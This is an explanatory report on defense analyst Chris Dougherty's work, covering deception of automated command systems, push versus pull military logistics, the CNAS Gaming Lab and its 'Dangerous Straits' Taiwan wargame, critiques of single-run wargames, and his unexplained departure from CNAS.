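The other measure is deception. China and Russia are automating command partly to make up for weaknesses in their personnel. Xi Jinping has complained that some Chinese commanders cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Dougherty wanted American forces to mislead these automated systems so that enemy commanders could no longer rely on them. American systems would be vulnerable to the same deception. Dougherty discussed how to maintain trust in American networks and data, but did not explain how a junior commander would know that an AI system had been deceived.

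Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, had greater hopes for AI and autonomy. His Third Offset Strategy aimed to use them throughout American battle networks, the linked sensors, command posts and weapons, to restore the military's lead over China and Russia. Dougherty cited Work's view that "algorithmic warfare" between such systems would be a critical part of modern combat, but did not expect the technology to restore that lead. He wanted it to extend an advantage he thought the United States already had in the skill and initiative of its people. In 2019 he had credited the Third Offset with recognizing the danger early, but complained that the Pentagon was too focused on "silver bullet" technologies.

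### Supplying forces when communications fail

Dougherty acknowledged in 2021 that dispersing forces makes them harder to supply as well as harder to destroy. He addressed that problem in CNAS's *Buying Time* (2023). He argued that the Pentagon had saved money since the Cold War by cutting support for its combat units, leaving a supply system that was already strained by peacetime operations and that China and Russia could hit with missiles and cyberattacks.

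Supplies now move from rear depots through intermediate bases to units at the front. Dougherty uses "adaptive logistics" to mean supply methods that change with the threat, the demand and the information available. Under this approach, the rear, intermediate and forward zones would operate largely independently in the first weeks of a war. Forward units would get by with minimal support, intermediate bases would launch attacks instead of mainly passing supplies along, and the American homeland would serve as a base for long-range strikes.

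The way units get supplies would change too. The U.S. Air Force's *Push Logistics* (2025) explains that in a "pull" system, units order replacements for the supplies they use, while in a "push" system, logisticians send supplies based on a forecast, without waiting for an order. Pull is more efficient in peacetime, but it needs working communications.

A hypothetical island airfield has 300,000 gallons of fuel. Its aircraft burn 50,000 gallons a day, and a delivery of 150,000 gallons takes three days. Under a pull system, the airfield orders more when its stock falls to 200,000 gallons, at the end of the second day. The ship arrives at the end of the fifth day, when 50,000 gallons are left. If jamming blocks the order, no ship comes and the fuel runs out at the end of the sixth day.

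Under push, the depot starts sending fuel without orders when it stops hearing from the airfield. It dispatches 150,000 gallons at the end of the second day and the same amount every three days after that. If the forecast is right, the airfield gets the same fuel it would have ordered. If the aircraft are burning 70,000 gallons a day, the tanks run dry during the fifth day, before the first ship arrives. If they are burning only 30,000, the second ship can unload only 90,000 gallons and has 60,000 left over, while some other base may be running short. Once communications return, the depot can go back to filling orders.

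Push therefore needs good forecasts and spare stock. Dougherty wanted better data collection and modeling, with AI to help manage supplies. RAND's *Advancing Combat Support to Sustain Agile Combat Employment Concepts* recommended that the Air Force's Pacific command work out in advance which items to push to forward bases, in what quantities and how often. It also suggested buying some buffer stock.

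Dougherty identified four areas for investment:

- overseas forces and bases that can better withstand attack;
- a larger and more varied fleet of transport aircraft, ships, trucks and refueling tankers;
- information systems that let logisticians track supplies while keeping the data secure;
- a larger and better-trained logistics workforce.

He argued that these would be affordable compared with major changes to combat forces and might produce more usable combat power for each dollar. The comparison is reasonable, since an aircraft can't contribute to a campaign without fuel. But tankers and transport ships are expensive too, and their value is harder to see before a war starts.

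The Pentagon has since given the problem more attention. Williamson, in *elevation of logistics in joint warfighting*, describes supply under attack as a key focus of the annual wargame held by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military also has a joint concept for supply under attack. In January 2025, more than 50 specialists from the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency took part in a tabletop exercise that simulated failures of communications, computers and power. It exposed weaknesses at home and overseas, and a second exercise in April examined transport and computer networks. In September the Air Force was still developing its plan for push supply, and one of its senior logisticians said some organizations were further along than others.

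More wargames may not improve supply. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, reports that logistics wargames have become much more frequent over six years but keep revealing the same problems, including weak command structures, outdated systems and limited resources. The findings rarely change how forces are designed or what the Pentagon prioritizes. Geography also makes supply harder. According to Brookings, the United States built up its transport fleet under Reagan and expanded its Middle Eastern bases during the wars of the 2000s and 2010s, but its main strategic concern is now elsewhere.

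## The CNAS Gaming Lab, its collaborators and Dougherty's departure

CNAS (2020) announced its Gaming Lab in October 2020, with Dougherty and Becca Wasser as co-leads. By then, Dougherty was already running the games for his 2021 report. The lab is part of the center's Defense Program. All its games are unclassified, so people without security clearances can play.

The lab runs three kinds of exercise. Operational wargames, Dougherty's specialty, examine how forces would fight a campaign. Strategy games add diplomacy and economics. In one, "When the Chips Are Down", players explored how China could pressure Taiwan's semiconductor industry and how Taipei and Washington could respond. Expert elicitation exercises are looser and use scenarios and tabletop discussions to draw out specialists' judgment.

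### What Dougherty and Wasser wanted from games

The co-leads explained their approach in an Army War College podcast, Dougherty, Wasser and Gilliam's *Like Your Brain Has Just Gone to the Gym* (2020). Dougherty said games help analysts develop new concepts, teach players what a situation is like from the inside, and train the next generation of analysts and designers. An officer may know from a briefing slide that satellite links could fail early in a war, but Dougherty thought that experiencing such a failure in a game gave people a richer and longer-lasting understanding.

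Wasser talked more about who plays in wargames. Organizers tend to invite the same people, so she looked for new names in print and called offices where she knew nobody. The lab also chose unfamiliar scenarios, which players used to the standard ones sometimes resisted.

Dougherty admitted that more than a couple of his games had disappointed him. He wanted players to explore a new way of war, but many had spent 20 or 30 years learning the old one. They would start by suppressing the enemy's air defenses and then work through operations in sequence, as in the Gulf War. He already knew from earlier games that this didn't work, and he was tempted to steer players toward the ideas he wanted to test, but he recognized that this would mean "putting your finger on the scale".

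The temptation matters for the 2021 report because Dougherty led the games, interpreted the results and argued for the concept that came out of them. He described one safeguard. Group W, the firm that modeled the fighting in Latvia, checked whether a result came from luck or from one player's odd choice. But Group W also helped develop the games, so it was probably better able to catch a fluke than a mistaken assumption it shared with the designers.

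Playing online made the judging less transparent. Teams recorded their moves on slides, and the organizers worked out the results afterward. Occasionally a move disappeared because a file hadn't transferred properly. Dougherty also expected artificial intelligence and unmanned systems to make modern war harder to represent in a game simple enough to play.

### Wasser, Pettyjohn and McGrady

Wasser had led wargames at RAND and, before that, worked as a research analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies. She also taught an undergraduate wargaming course at Georgetown University. At CNAS she worked on games about Chinese economic coercion, whereas Dougherty's games usually covered military campaigns. She is now defense lead at Bloomberg Economics and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS.

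Stacie Pettyjohn spent more than ten years at RAND. According to her biography from the U.S. House of Representatives, she co-directed the Center for Gaming there from 2014 to 2020, a period that includes RAND's work on *Hedgemony* for Mattis. She had designed games about new operational concepts, information warfare and nuclear escalation. She joined CNAS in 2021 as director of the Defense Program and still holds that job. She also teaches a graduate wargaming course at Johns Hopkins, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Stacie Pettyjohn*.

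Ed McGrady brought 30 years of wargaming experience. Dougherty said that he himself proposed bold designs and that McGrady, who had already tried them, could explain why they failed. McGrady is still an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS and is a principal of MonksHood Media.

### "Dangerous Straits"

The lab's best-known game from Dougherty's time there simulated a war over Taiwan. It was played in one day for NBC's *Meet the Press* and broadcast in May 2022. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty wrote CNAS's report on the game, *Dangerous Straits* (2022).

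The three authors had different roles in the game, according to the participant list from CNAS (2022). Dougherty was on the blue team, which played US defense officials, with CNAS board chair Michèle Flournoy, retired Air Force general Mike Holmes, and members of Congress Mike Gallagher and Mikie Sherrill, among others. Wasser was on the red team, which represented China's Central Military Commission. Pettyjohn and McGrady were in the "white cell", which ran the scenario and judged the moves.

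The game was set in 2027. According to Seitz and Ji's *Wargaming Taiwan*, the judges worked from public information about each side's forces but credited China with weapons it was likely to have by then, such as the H-20 stealth bomber. Holmes thought they judged well. He also said the game dealt with high-level strategic decisions and did not test particular weapons. In *A China #Wargame Meets the Press* (2022), Rocky Mountain Navy was less impressed by what was shown on screen, comparing it to a "BOGSAT", gamers' slang for a bunch of guys sitting around a table.

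Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* has the fullest account of the three rounds. In the scenario, a new government in Taipei sought permanent independence, and China responded by invading. The red team seized Taiwan's outer islands and immediately attacked American bases in Japan and on Guam, hoping to slow the American response. The team failed to kill Taiwan's president or take Taipei quickly. American aircraft flying from the Philippines fought an inconclusive air battle over the island.

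China then struck air bases and fuel depots in Australia, followed by targets in Hawaii and Alaska. The blue team dispersed its forces around the region and attacked Chinese ports and ships, but did not strike targets deep inside China. As its progress slowed, the red team set off a nuclear device over the eastern Pacific as a warning. The blue team took this for a bluff and kept fighting. By the end, China held Taipei and much of northern Taiwan, but had lost a tremendous number of ships and aircraft. Both sides had used up most of their best munitions, and neither was clearly ahead as a ground war was about to start.

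The opening strikes were the most disputed move of the game. Flournoy called them a blunder because they practically guaranteed that Japan and Australia would join the war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who had planned for Taiwan's defense, called the early attacks beyond Taiwan "unrealistic". Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the National Defense University who headed the red team, replied that his team expected Japan to support the United States whatever China did, so it made sense to hit the bases while that was still relatively easy. Clinton Hinote, then the Air Force's head of strategy, agreed that China would have this incentive and compared it to Japan's in December 1941.

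Wuthnow's reasoning is a problem for Dougherty's 2021 proposal to spread information systems across more countries. Doing so deters China only if China hopes to keep those countries out of the war. Chinese teams in his earlier games had hoped to keep Japan out, but the red team in this game decided that Japan would join anyway, so the prospect of a wider war no longer deterred it. The team also struck Hawaii and Alaska, showing less caution about American territory than the Russian team had in the earlier Baltic game.

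The blue team's restraint fits Dougherty's views better. He had argued that American leaders would hesitate to order widespread strikes on mainland China, and his team avoided them. But because he was on the team, its restraint is weak evidence of what other Americans would do.

### What the authors recommended

Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty concluded that neither side was likely to have the upper hand after the first week, and that the war would probably be long. They also warned that China might brandish nuclear weapons, or stage a limited demonstration of them, despite its policy of never using them first. Pettyjohn said she was most surprised by how quickly the game escalated and by the blue team's refusal to believe the nuclear threat.

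They wanted the Pentagon to keep investing in long-range precision weapons and undersea forces, gain access to more bases in the region, plan more closely with Japan and Australia, and study how a war with China might escalate. They also wanted it to plan for a long war, and for how to end one on good terms, as well as for defeating a quick invasion. This was a significant addition to the 2018 strategy, which had concentrated on stopping a rapid conquest. In the game, the United States stopped the rapid conquest but depleted its missile stocks and still had a war to fight.

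They argued that Congress should fund improvements through the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a set of Pentagon spending programs for the region, and help shape Taiwan's defenses. They wanted Taiwan to buy weapons that are hard to destroy or cheap enough to lose, train its active and reserve forces more, and stockpile supplies.

### How much can one game show?

CNAS played "Dangerous Straits" once. In *The Art of War(games)*, a master's paper at the University of Minnesota, Breeze (2025) praised the game for including nuclear weapons but objected that it stopped after six days, just when the hardest decisions would begin. (According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the three rounds represented perhaps several weeks.) Breeze preferred the approach of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, which played its invasion game many times with different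 players and assumptions.

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* covers 24 games. Breeze reports that 18 of them used assumptions less favorable to the United States and that American aircraft losses in those 18 ranged from 90 to 774. CSIS could have reported either figure if it had run only one of those games.

Dougherty played in the CSIS series. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022) describes an August 2022 game in which he and Daniel Rice, an airpower analyst, commanded the American side. They lost an aircraft carrier on their first turn. China landed more than 30 battalions, but American strikes then cut off all their supplies, leaving Chinese soldiers foraging for food. Dougherty observed that a game lasting only days tends to end with the United States in a dire position. He said the United States almost always wins if play continues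 until American reinforcements arrive, though with heavy losses. His observation, made less than two months after CNAS published *Dangerous Straits*, supports Breeze's complaint about stopping early.

Playing more games can't expose an assumption that is the same in every game. According to Breeze, CSIS assumed in its invasion games that air-to-air missiles would not run short. Seitz and Ji raise a more basic problem, which is that nobody dies in a wargame. In their experience, players use nuclear weapons more readily than they would expect real leaders to. CNAS's warning about a Chinese nuclear demonstration is especially open to this doubt because it came from one team on one day.

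Wargamers generally reply that they aren't trying to predict wars. Seitz and Ji argue that most of the value comes from watching people make choices and hearing their reasons. Pettyjohn sees a game as a safe way to explore a terrible event so that people can prevent it or prepare for it. In Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*, Wasser called wargames a "safe to fail environment" and a powerful way to communicate with decision-makers.

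This is a good defense of much of "Dangerous Straits". Wuthnow's argument for attacking Japan is worth a planner's attention even if China would never act on it, and one game was enough to bring it out. But "Dangerous Straits" also made claims about likelihood, such as that a war would probably be long, and a single game can't support those. Other games give them some support. Hinote said this game "rhymes" with many results of the Air Force's more detailed wargames, and most of the CSIS games ended with Chinese and American-led forces stalemated on Taiwan after about three weeks. Outsiders can't check the Air Force's games, however. Mark Cancian, who oversaw the CSIS series, saw openness as one of the main advantages of think-tank games, since the public can at least examine their assumptions.

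### Departure from CNAS

Dougherty no longer works at CNAS. The center published *Buying Time* in April 2023, and by May 2026 its website described him as a ["former Senior Fellow"]. Its lists of resident and adjunct experts from September 2026 include Pettyjohn, Wasser and McGrady but not Dougherty.

 CNAS gives no date for the change on the page announcing *Buying Time*, and CNAS does not explain his absence from the lists.

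In May 2022, CNAS's *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022) still called Wasser "co-lead" of the Gaming Lab. By October 2024, CNAS (2024) was calling her the lab's "lead", so Dougherty had probably given up his own role as co-lead by then. He may have left the center at the same time or later.

Web and news searches did not show when Dougherty left CNAS or what his next job was. Two old author notes, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Chris Dougherty* and *Chris Dougherty* (2026) from War Room, the Army War College's online journal, still give his CNAS title in the present tense. George M. Dougherty, who writes about military AI, is a different person.
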